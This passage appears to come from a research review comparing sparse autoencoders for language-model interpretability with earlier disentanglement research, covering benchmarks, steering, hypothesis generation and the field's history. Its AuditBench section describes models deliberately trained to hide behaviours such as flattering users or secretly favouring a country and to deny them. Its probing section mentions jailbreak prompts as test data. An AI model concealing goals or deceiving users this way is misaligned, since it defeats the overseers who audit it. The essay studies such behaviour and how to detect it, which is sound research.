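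A linear map from the activation $x$ to its error vector $x-\hat{x}$ explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, so SAEs fail systematically in certain directions. The predictable part shrank with larger dictionaries, which suggests that it contains features the smaller dictionaries had not learned.

In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same over a wide range of dictionary sizes as long as L0 did not change. It was harder for new SAEs to reconstruct than the predictable part, and the latents they learned from it were harder to interpret. Yet it harmed the language model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it does not look like noise that later layers ignore. A slower search for better codes reduced it only slightly, so the encoder is probably not the main cause.

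The unpredictable part shrank when more latents could be active. This could happen if activations contain more simultaneous features than the SAE's L0 allows, or if they have a dense component, as Gao and colleagues suggested. Curved concepts could also explain it, since a limited number of straight directions can only approximate a curve. The experiments do not distinguish these explanations, but all three conflict with the assumption that a few one-dimensional features account for nearly all of an activation.

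### Neighbouring tokens

*Priors in Time* also uses activations from two language models to test the SAE's assumption that tokens are independent and that active latents have the same distribution at every position. The number of dimensions in which activations vary rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial comparison signal whose statistics did not change over time. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the space spanned by the 500 preceding activations, but even 500 unrelated vectors can span a large space.

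The rising dimension is a problem for a fixed cap on the number of active latents. If activations near some point vary in at least as many directions as there are latents allowed by the cap, nearby activations must use different latents to be reconstructed accurately. The simplest case is a circle with one active latent per input. Each latent covers an arc, and the active latent must change at the edge of each arc.

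The SAE's assumption that tokens are independent probably does less harm than the VAE's assumption that factors are independent did, because an SAE encodes each token separately and its loss adds no extra penalty when the same latent is active on fifty tokens in a row. However, the SAE cannot use earlier tokens to resolve an ambiguous code.

*Priors in Time* introduces an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse part for what is new. On stories, the predictable part followed the boundaries between events, while ordinary SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word. Yet the new method explained almost the same share of variance as a BatchTopK SAE (0.73 against 0.72 on stories, and 0.79 for both on web text), so we cannot tell from a good fit which assumption is right. The new method puts no sparsity penalty on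 the predictable part, which made up at least about three-quarters of the reconstruction's length.

### Sparsity in the network or in the method

A TopK SAE with $k=50$ uses at most 50 latents per input, even on pure noise, so the sparsity of its code is not evidence that the network's activations are sparse. A useful control would be artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones but drawn from a normal distribution, which has no sparse directions. If an SAE needed many more active latents to reach the same error on the artificial data than on the real data, the real activations would have sparse structure. Repeating the comparison on a network with random weights would show how much of this structure comes from the text, since random layers can pass on the sparsity of their inputs.

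The shape of the error curve would also be informative. If about 100 features were active on a typical input, the error of a sufficiently large and well-trained SAE should fall steeply until L0 reached 100 and then level off. A third kind of evidence would be interventions showing that a few active latents are enough to preserve the model's behaviour and that the rest of the activation makes little difference. At the usual settings, however, the unpredictable part of the SAE's error does affect behaviour. The retraining experiment of Sun and colleagues successfully tests where a property comes from, but it traces density to the network rather than sparsity.

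The evidence is strongest for the claims that features are directions and that activations are sums of them, and weakest for the claim that only a few features are active at once. A mix of sparse features and a smaller number of dense signals fits the results better than sparsity alone.

Disentanglement researchers also adopted their main assumption before testing it. The VAE's independent normal prior made the penalty easy to compute. Standard datasets such as dSprites were built with independent factors, so they could not reveal the problems that arise when factors are correlated. SAE researchers took sparsity from an older theory of the visual cortex and from small artificial networks, and most direct tests on language models came after the method was already popular. Synthetic benchmarks built with linear features are also limited by their construction, since they cannot reveal curved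 concepts.

A wrong assumption may be easier to correct for in SAEs than in VAEs. When a VAE has entangled two correlated factors, there is little evidence of how to separate them, and the known corrections used labels or specially chosen pairs of images. An SAE that divides a circle among eight latents still contains the circle's plane, and the pattern of which latents are active together can reveal it without labels. Bhalla and colleagues nonetheless regard grouping latents this way as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the pattern less clear.

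## Usefulness on practical tasks

Locatello and colleagues found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the amount of labelled data needed, and asked researchers to demonstrate concrete benefits. The natural test for SAEs is to compare them with simpler methods on a task that can be described without mentioning SAEs, such as detecting harmful requests. SAEs have mostly lost these comparisons when the user already knew which concept to look for, but have done better when the user wanted to find out which concepts matter.

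### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an experiment that used classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. A harmful request still counted as one if it came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. The team trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. Some test prompts contained harmful text but asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as putting it in capitals.

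The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe, a linear classifier that uses every coordinate of the activation, can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A classifier restricted to a few latents is less able to do so if those latents track the right concepts.

Instead, the dense probe did better on unfamiliar prompts. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.999 (guessing scores 0.5). The best single latents scored lower, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat data. Classifiers with five or more latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones.

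The SAE's reconstruction error explains some of this, because the SAE discarded information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe trained on the reconstructions instead of the activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs because the dense probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best tie. The SAE had also helped the dense probe by revealing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final classifiers. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned them.

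### What a probing test measures

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether an SAE decomposes activations correctly. Marks argued that even with a perfect SAE, classifiers built on a few latents might generalise no better than dense probes. Marks would consider it a fairer test of interpretability if people could use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier may use.

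A simple argument supports Marks's view. If the network has a direction for harmful intent, a dense probe can learn that direction from labelled examples. A perfect SAE would have the same direction in its dictionary, but it computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain more information about the request than the activation does. The SAE could only help by narrowing the search to fewer directions, or by using its threshold to filter out interference from other features.

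A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. They also took the gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts. But the network may have no single feature for harmful intent. The probe could then be combining many features, and the SAE might have made no mistake. DeepMind's experiment is therefore better evidence about usefulness than about whether the dictionary is correct. The team wrote that it had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat linear probes.

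### Classification with little or noisy data

Picking out a single SAE latent is a narrower search than fitting a dense probe, which should matter most when labels are scarce. In principle, 17 yes-or-no labels are enough to identify one of 131,072 latents, whereas a dense probe on Gemma-2-9B has to fit 3,584 weights. Disentanglement researchers had also hoped that their representations would reduce the number of labels needed.

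Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for this advantage in 113 classification tasks, including recognising happy tweets, front-page headlines and the names of basketball players. For each task, they built SAE classifiers by sparse probing, as in SAEBench, but with 16 or 128 latents. They compared these with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods, including nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

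Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score would get better test scores if SAE classifiers were among the options. They chose this design because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would pick an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without the option. Adding SAEs also gave no meaningful improvement with training sets as small as two examples, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data. To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. The SAE again showed no advantage.

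Averages over such tasks are not a clean test of the dictionary, because few people would expect a network to have a single feature for front-page headlines. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true features might help only a little with probing, and Marks makes a similar point.

One failure does expose a fault in a particular latent. The latent seemed to respond to mentions of living rooms, and it scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room". When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase. Templeton and colleagues found many latents that responded to the same concept in several languages, but a user can't assume that a given latent will.

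An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs on one biology-related dataset. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, not only its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the competitors a way to use the whole prompt too. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, their improved probe computes

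$$\sum_t \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}\;(x_t\cdot v),$$

where it learns $q$ to decide which tokens matter and $v$ to decide what to look for in them. With this probe among the competitors, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

### Steering with a named concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model to include them in its answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly matched it. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 short texts, written mostly by language models.

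A language model judged each steered answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
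| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the 144 texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Main direction of variation among texts with the concept (PCA) | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

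An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most about one in six answers steered by the SAE succeeded on all three counts. The linear probe scored even lower, although it was among the best detectors, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer a model well toward that concept.

For detection, most of the SAEs' deficit came from the descriptions. Choosing the latent with labelled texts closed about 90% of the gap to the best method. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic descriptions are partly responsible for the deficit, since they often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. But simple word counts did about as well as the chosen latents, so a high detection score on these texts is not very impressive. Choosing latents with labelled texts didn't improve steering.

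### Selecting latents with labels

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They then measured how well the activity of each latent in a Gemma Scope SAE predicted each tag. After dropping tags with few posts and latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best tag-latent pairs. To steer the model, they held the latent at a constant value, which they chose for each pair by testing a range of strengths.

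On several forums, the average steering score was about as high as AxBench's score for LoRA, roughly 0.6 for Gemma-2-9B, and much higher than the 0.14–0.19 that AxBench reports for SAEs on the same model. Prompting was still better overall. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure also worked at a layer and on forums they had not used to tune it, but they failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

Jørgensen and Hansen say they differ from AxBench in choosing the strength separately for each concept, but Wu and colleagues report doing the same. A more important difference is that AxBench scores every method on every concept in a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags for which the SAE had a promising latent. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on their own tags. Prompting did better with these simpler tags than with the original descriptions, so LoRA might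 have improved too.

Jørgensen and Hansen used labels only to choose among vectors that the SAE had already learned without them. The result is therefore evidence that unsupervised training can find directions that control the model's output in ways people can name. Even when they skipped the check for influence on the output, the latents they selected steered nearly as well, which suggests that a latent's activity often predicts its effect on the output. The experiment doesn't show that the dictionary has a good latent for a concept someone chooses in advance, or that a user could find it without labels. Picking the best of fifty VAE runs also required labels.

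A user who has labels could also train a direction from them, without an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run ReFT-r1 or the difference between averages on their tags, so it is unclear whether searching the SAE's dictionary works better. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see SAEs mainly as a research tool.

### Generating hypotheses about text

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that these negative results all come from tasks in which the user supplies the concept. Anyone who can name a concept can write a prompt or collect examples of it, and both are strong alternatives to an SAE. Listing the concepts that might matter is much harder when nobody has named them, and an SAE produces such a list automatically.

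Their main example is a method that the same five researchers had developed, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It looks for concepts in texts that predict an outcome, such as which version of a headline gets more clicks, in three steps:

1. It trains an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts.
2. It fits a regression with an L1 penalty to select, for instance, the 20 latents that best predict the outcome together.
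3. It has a language model describe each selected latent in words, based on texts that activate it strongly and weakly.

The description then becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. Researchers can test it by labelling new texts for the concept, without using the SAE again.

Movva and colleagues also prove how much a poor description can cost. For an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1, let $S(L)$ be the difference in the average of $Y$ between texts that activate the latent and texts that do not. Let $S(C)$ be the same difference for the described concept. Then

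$$|S(C)-S(L)| \;\le\; \frac{1-\min(a,b)}{\min\big(P(C=0),\,P(L=0)\big)},$$

where $a$ is the share of texts with the concept that activate the latent, and $b$ is the share of activating texts that contain the concept. Suppose that 80% of reviews that activate a latent are positive, compared with 50% of other reviews. If $a$ and $b$ are both at least 0.9, and the latent and concept each occur in 5% of reviews, reviews with the concept must be more often positive by at least 19 percentage points. For a latent with a difference of only 5 points, the bound guarantees nothing, so testing on new texts is essential.

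The SAE method produced 60 hypotheses from headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, and 45 of them were statistically significant on new texts. The best of three competing methods produced 24 significant hypotheses. The competitors included topic modelling and methods in which a language model proposes the hypotheses. The SAE method cost less than a tenth as much as the language-model methods. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, it also did better than selecting coordinates of the embeddings directly, a comparison that tests whether the SAE is needed.

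A concept may predict an outcome merely because both depend on a third variable. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) therefore extends the method to let researchers account for other variables when selecting latents. Considering many hypotheses also makes chance findings more likely. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to economics, therefore pairs hypothesis generation with statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

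### Accidental patterns in training data

Model developers can use the same approach to look for unintended patterns in their data. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 latents with descriptions activated anywhere in each text. The texts can come from any source, so one SAE can help compare the outputs of many other models.

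To find unexpected links, they looked for latents that often occur together but have unrelated descriptions. They measured co-occurrence with normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

which is 0 if latents $i$ and $j$ occur independently and 1 if they only occur together. In a test with a known answer, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them in some orders but not in others.

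In 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an openly documented language model, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with latents for hope in the responses. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the examples. When they tested Tulu-3 itself, they found that it had learned to add the sentence to its answers to multi-part problems that involved a character, and sometimes even to answers to programming questions. The language-model baseline did not find the pattern. Counting repeated phrases might have found the sentence, but probably not the kinds of prompts that triggered it.

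Language-model baselines for comparing datasets cost two to eight times as much as the SAE and found smaller differences on average. One confirmed difference was that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. Jiang and colleagues note that the method can only find patterns for which the SAE has learned latents, and that absorption may hide some of those patterns.

Simple methods do well on some discovery tasks too. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a punctuation latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing in one dataset, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They later reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary logistic regression over other text and checking where it responded most strongly. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both an SAE latent and logistic regression could be used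 to find wrong labels. However, on the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, the single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the wrong labels.

Marks is more interested in what happens after the discovery. When a classifier uses gender as a clue to profession, the training data may never separate gender from profession. A developer then has no labelled examples that isolate gender, but can still recognise the gender latents and switch them off. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on this task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still expects interpretability to help where no such shortcut exists.

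### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) tested whether SAEs help to find problems in models. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to confess it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

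The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Some other tools that read or change activations helped on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but not on models trained on example conversations.

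The SAE tool was quite limited. It showed the agent the latents that were most active on 50 generic prompts, and those prompts may never trigger a behaviour that depends on a particular subject. The SAE was also probably trained on the original Llama model, in which case it could not have learned features that the new training created. Sheshadri and colleagues found more generally that tools could reveal good evidence without helping the agent, because the agent might ignore the tool, be distracted by irrelevant output or fail to turn the evidence into a guess. A person, or a more capable agent, might make better use of the same latents.

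SAEs had looked more promising in an earlier auditing exercise at Anthropic. But Marks, who worked on both projects, says that ordinary semantic search through the training data was also a good baseline there. An outside auditor might not have access to that data and would then need other tools.

There is better evidence that sparse dictionaries can reveal how a model reaches an answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study, which Peng, Movva and colleagues describe, researchers used a close relative of the SAE to examine a language model as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had chosen its rhyme in advance. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the poem.

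### When usefulness requires identifiability

A discovery can be useful even if the dictionary that led to it is not unique. If two SAEs trained with different seeds lead to different hypotheses about headlines, researchers can test both sets on new headlines and keep the hypotheses that hold up. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that such tests can catch the errors of an unreliable latent, whereas in detection and steering those errors directly harm the result.

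Testing on new data removes false discoveries, but it does not reveal important concepts that no latent tracks, because the method produces no hypotheses about them to test. A second SAE may find some of what the first one missed, but researchers cannot tell how much both missed.

Steering and monitoring fall in between. A developer can test one fixed latent on labelled examples and use it for as long as it works, whether or not another training run would find it. After retraining the SAE, the developer would have to check specifically for that latent. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, reconstructions became accurate long before the latents settled, which suggests that checking only overall reconstruction accuracy could miss the latent's disappearance.

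Stability across random seeds does not guarantee usefulness. The PCA direction in AxBench does not depend on the seed, but it did worse than the SAE at both detection and steering.

Identifiability matters most to realists who hope to check every feature in a model for danger, because that requires a dictionary that is correct and nearly complete. Marks never expected such a dictionary from SAEs and treats them as a sophisticated kind of clustering, loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. Marks says researchers who did hope for a complete list have more reason to change their minds.

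## The decline of disentanglement research after 2019

Some researchers changed their minds about SAEs in 2025, much as others seemed to lose interest in disentanglement after 2019. The earlier loss of interest is surprisingly hard to document.

### Evidence of a decline

No published count appears to track disentanglement papers year by year. The closest figure is from *Disentangling disentanglement* (Prabhu, 2020), which counted a dozen papers with "disentanglement" in the title at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 main-track papers that year and 5,286 in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026). A dozen papers made up 0.8% of the conference in 2019 but would have made up only 0.2% in 2025, when it would have taken 44 to keep the 2019 share. A topic could therefore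 become much less visible at NeurIPS even if the number of papers on it stayed the same.

Nobody seems to have published a matching count for 2025. If matched exactly, Prabhu's search term would also miss titles that contain "disentangled", such as the 2019 study's.

Other evidence comes from ICLR, a conference that publishes all its submissions, including rejected ones. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) lists the 20 keywords that authors chose most often each year. "Variational autoencoder" (VAE) entered the list in 2019 and left it in 2020. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) maps 24,445 abstracts submitted from 2017 to 2024 and finds that VAEs "got out of fashion". But VAEs have many uses besides disentanglement, and a keyword can drop out of the top 20 just because others grow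 faster.

Workshops and citations don't settle whether disentanglement research declined, either. A 2017 NeurIPS workshop on disentanglement had more than 20 papers and talks, by Prabhu's count. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)* that their workshop at the computer-vision conference ICCV accepted nine papers in 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different conferences and the older one includes talks. New methods still appear under the name disentanglement, as in *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025), which cites dSprites. In March 2026, the website Paper Digest ranked the 2019 critique by Locatello and colleagues twelfth in influence among ICML papers from 2019. However, some of its citations come from other fields, such as the work on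 interpretability by Mueller and colleagues.

The decline is therefore an impression. Disentanglement's share of machine learning papers probably fell, given how fast the field grew, but none of these sources shows that the number of papers fell. Anyone could check both for at least one conference using the ICLR data. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) analysed a version with titles and abstracts for 36,113 submissions, with the yearly count rising from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. Searching these for "disentangl" and removing the papers that use the word in its everyday sense would give the number and share for each year.

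### From the β-VAE to causal representation learning

The rapid growth before 2019 is better documented than the decline after it. Five of the six methods and five of the six scores in the 2019 study date from 2018. The exceptions are the β-VAE, which came out in 2017, and its score.

Work on disentanglement continued after the 2019 study won a best-paper award at ICML. The dozen NeurIPS papers appeared half a year later, and the same conference hosted a disentanglement challenge. Locatello and colleagues released a software library and more than 10,000 trained models, which made further research easier.

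In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) advised practitioners to use a few labels or weak supervision, which means indirect hints such as pairs of related images. They also asked for experiments on more varied datasets, since most researchers still used the same synthetic ones. They pointed to a 2019 proposal for using stability to choose models without labels. SAE researchers later used agreement between training runs for a similar purpose.

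Several of the 2019 authors then moved towards causal representation learning, which looks for high-level variables that may influence one another. Three of them, Bernhard Schölkopf, Locatello and Stefan Bauer, helped to write a paper that set out the new program. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *causal representation learning* page describes disentanglement as the special case in which the variables are independent. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a pendulum's angle and a lamp's position together determine the position and length of a shadow. A method that requires independent factors cannot describe this scene properly. Causal representation learning remains an active field, and *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) presents it as a way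 to build generative models that people can interpret.

Other researchers continued to use the word "disentanglement", but for a different task. Wang and colleagues distinguish methods that give each factor its own coordinate from methods that give each broad kind of information its own vector, such as one vector for a person's identity and one for their pose. Researchers tested the coordinate methods, which are more similar to SAEs, on simple synthetic data but did not put them to practical use. They used the vector methods for practical tasks such as swapping faces and analysing video.

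### Why researchers moved on

The impossibility theorem is unlikely to explain the decline on its own. Specialists had known a similar result for nonlinear mixtures since 1999, and Locatello and colleagues describe their own theorem as perhaps unsurprising. They also write that the lack of guarantees in nonlinear independent component analysis partly motivated machine-learning alternatives. The earlier result therefore did not prevent the boom in disentanglement research, and may even have encouraged it. Unlike the earlier work, the 2019 study also trained 12,600 models, which showed the problem in practice.

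Topics without such a theorem also declined. *Vision Language Models* (2025) surveys papers from three large conferences and finds that self-supervised learning, meta-learning and graph networks either lost share or levelled off. By 2025, about 40% of the papers at two of these conferences were about models that combine images and language. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares 2019–2021 with 2022–2024 and finds that classical machine-learning topics fell even in absolute numbers. Disentanglement might well have lost share even without the 2019 study.

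The success of large pretrained models may help explain the decline, but its timing matches only part of it. Khanbayov and Kurban counted fewer than 340 papers a year on language models at five conferences through 2022, and 944 in 2023. Diffusion models, which now dominate image generation, were almost absent before 2021. But "variational autoencoder" had already dropped out of ICLR's top 20 in 2020. "Variational inference" dropped out the next year, when "contrastive learning" and "self-supervised learning" entered. Like VAEs, these methods learn representations without labels, for example by training a network to treat two altered copies of an image alike, but they don't try to separate factors. They may have drawn researchers away from VAEs before the large models did.

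Chen and colleagues, who organised the 2025 workshop, write that the field remained largely confined to synthetic data, and that complex real images and a lack of good benchmarks and agreed metrics held it back. They founded the workshop to fix these problems, so they have a reason to stress them, but the survey by Wang and colleagues reports the same problems for the coordinate methods.

A lack of practical benefits explains the decline less well than the 2019 results on sample efficiency suggest. In their commentary, Locatello and colleagues list studies that found disentanglement useful for fairness, for abstract visual reasoning and on data from real robots. Perhaps the benefits were too small or too specialised to hold people's attention once other methods improved. One of the nine workshop papers presents a method for editing photographs with a pretrained diffusion model, using a text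 prompt to specify what to change and a disentangled code to specify what to keep. The pretrained model does most of what VAE researchers once hoped to achieve with disentanglement alone.

These explanations predict different things, and researchers could test most of them with dated lists of papers and authors.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The theorem and the 2019 experiments | Work without labels shrinks soon after 2019, work with pairs or labels grows, and similar topics hold steady |
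| Unreliable scores | Work continues on tasks with one agreed score and shrinks where several compete |
| Toy datasets | Authors try the methods on real images, report failures and leave |
| Absent benefits | Fairness and robotics, where studies found benefits, keep their researchers |
| Newer methods | The decline follows the rise of contrastive learning and large models, and other older topics decline alongside |
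| Survival under another name | The same authors continue under headings such as causal representation learning |

The evidence so far best supports the last two rows. The 2019 study probably influenced where committed researchers went next, since several of its authors turned to weak supervision and causality. It is much less clear that the study drove away people who would otherwise have stayed.

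### The rise of SAEs and the change of course at DeepMind

Two teams introduced SAEs for language models in 2023, and enthusiasm peaked in 2024. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga credits much of this enthusiasm to Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and mentored many newcomers. Anthropic also briefly let the public talk to a version of its model Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

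There is no good yearly count for SAEs either. Khanbayov and Kurban found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the wider field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, at five conferences in 2025. That was 3.7 times as many as in 2024, but only 0.5% of all papers at those conferences. They counted extracted keywords and left out workshops, where new topics often appear first, so the figure can't be compared directly with Prabhu's 0.8%. Still, the two figures suggest that both programs were small even when they were fashionable.

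In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in a post that it would give SAEs a lower priority. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had helped develop the BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs, were among those who wrote it. They said that their disappointing results on harmful requests would not have been enough on their own to justify the decision. Other groups had also reported failures at probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, while the clear successes tended to involve simple or contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses should not be so hard to find.

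The team argued, in part, that the community's large effort on SAEs had made sense mainly because they might transform the whole field, and that this now looked unlikely. It still expected SAEs to help with puzzling model behaviour, and said it might return to them if someone made progress on their central problems. It suggested that future work should spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on understanding why SAEs fail. It also suggested looking for methods that need less compute, since someone who no longer expects to find the true features may not need the best possible dictionary.

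Marks replied that some of these failures should count against interpretability in general. If a method that does not try to interpret the model does better on a task, the task may not need interpretability. On this view, switching from SAEs to another interpretability method would not help.

In December 2025, Nanda described a broader change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda wrote that the team spent the first half of 2024 improving mediocre metrics without learning much, and made progress when it asked what SAEs could do. The team now picks a safety goal, finds a task on current models that stands in for it, and uses the task to check whether an idea works. It still allows open-ended exploration, but aims to stop after two weeks and look for such a task.

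Other researchers kept working on SAEs. agarriga calls the reaction against SAEs an overcorrection and proposes trying many more designs, such as one that uses earlier tokens to decide which latents to activate. In 2026, Nelson and colleagues published conditions under which two SAEs must agree, Chanin audited the benchmarks, and Vafaii and colleagues introduced BeFOND. This is closer to the kind of work the DeepMind team had recommended than to a field shutting down. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 conference papers a year by 2027, although that does not show how many would be about SAEs.

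### Old lessons and faster ones

SAE researchers took about as long to discover the problems with their method as disentanglement researchers had. The β-VAE appeared in 2017 and the large critical study in 2019. SAEs became popular in 2023, and most of the critical work on seeds, random networks and practical tasks appeared in 2025.

SAE researchers tested usefulness more thoroughly than disentanglement researchers had. By 2025, several groups had compared SAEs with strong alternatives on detection, steering and discovery. The 2019 study had tried only simple classifiers that predicted the known factors, and in 2025 the organisers of the disentanglement workshop were still calling for realistic tests. SAE researchers had an advantage because language models come with many tasks that people care about, whereas few people need to know the factors in disentanglement test images, such as the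 position of a white heart on a black background.

In 2023, before the boom in sparse autoencoder research, Bricken and colleagues compared trained one-layer transformers with random ones as a control. But such controls did not become a routine part of evaluating new autoencoder designs.

SAE researchers had to relearn other lessons. Träuble and colleagues showed in 2021 that correlated factors can make an entangled VAE fit the data better than a correct one. The SAE version of this problem, feature hedging, wasn't named until 2025. Developers also spent 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, which is measured without labels, even though the 2019 study had found that such scores did not identify the better VAEs. That finding was a good reason to check whether SAE scores had the same problem, though it did not prove that they would.

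VAE and SAE researchers both turned to theory late, although relevant theorems already existed. VAE researchers could have consulted the 1999 result on nonlinear mixtures, and SAE researchers Hillar and Sommer's 2011 proof.

Theofanis Karaletsos, who co-wrote *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* with Locatello, has also worked on both problems. In 2015 he worked on learning representations from known relations between samples, which Locatello and colleagues cite as a way around the lack of labels. Their SAE paper does not use such relations.

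### Learning from pairs

Pairs of related inputs can resolve the ambiguity behind the 2019 theorem. Single images don't determine whether a code should track an object's position and size or the same two factors rotated by 45 degrees. Suppose the training data include pairs of images in which an object has moved by $\Delta$ but kept its size. Only one coordinate changes in the correct code, while both change in the rotated code, one by $\Delta/\sqrt2$ and the other by $-\Delta/\sqrt2$. A method that minimizes the number of coordinates that change between the two images will therefore reject the rotated code. The method needs pairs in which few factors change, but it doesn't need labels showing which factor changed.

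Joshi and colleagues brought a similar idea to SAEs in 2025, using paired inputs that differ in a few concepts. To see why this could help, write the two activations as sums of feature directions and subtract:

$$x'-x=\sum_j (a'_j-a_j)\,f_j .$$

Subtracting one activation from the other cancels everything they share, including any dense signals that would violate the sparsity assumption. If 160 features are active on each input but only three differ, the difference is a sum of three vectors. The conditions of the classical uniqueness theorems are much easier to meet with three active features than with 160. But the code must allow negative values, because a feature can weaken or disappear from one input to the other.

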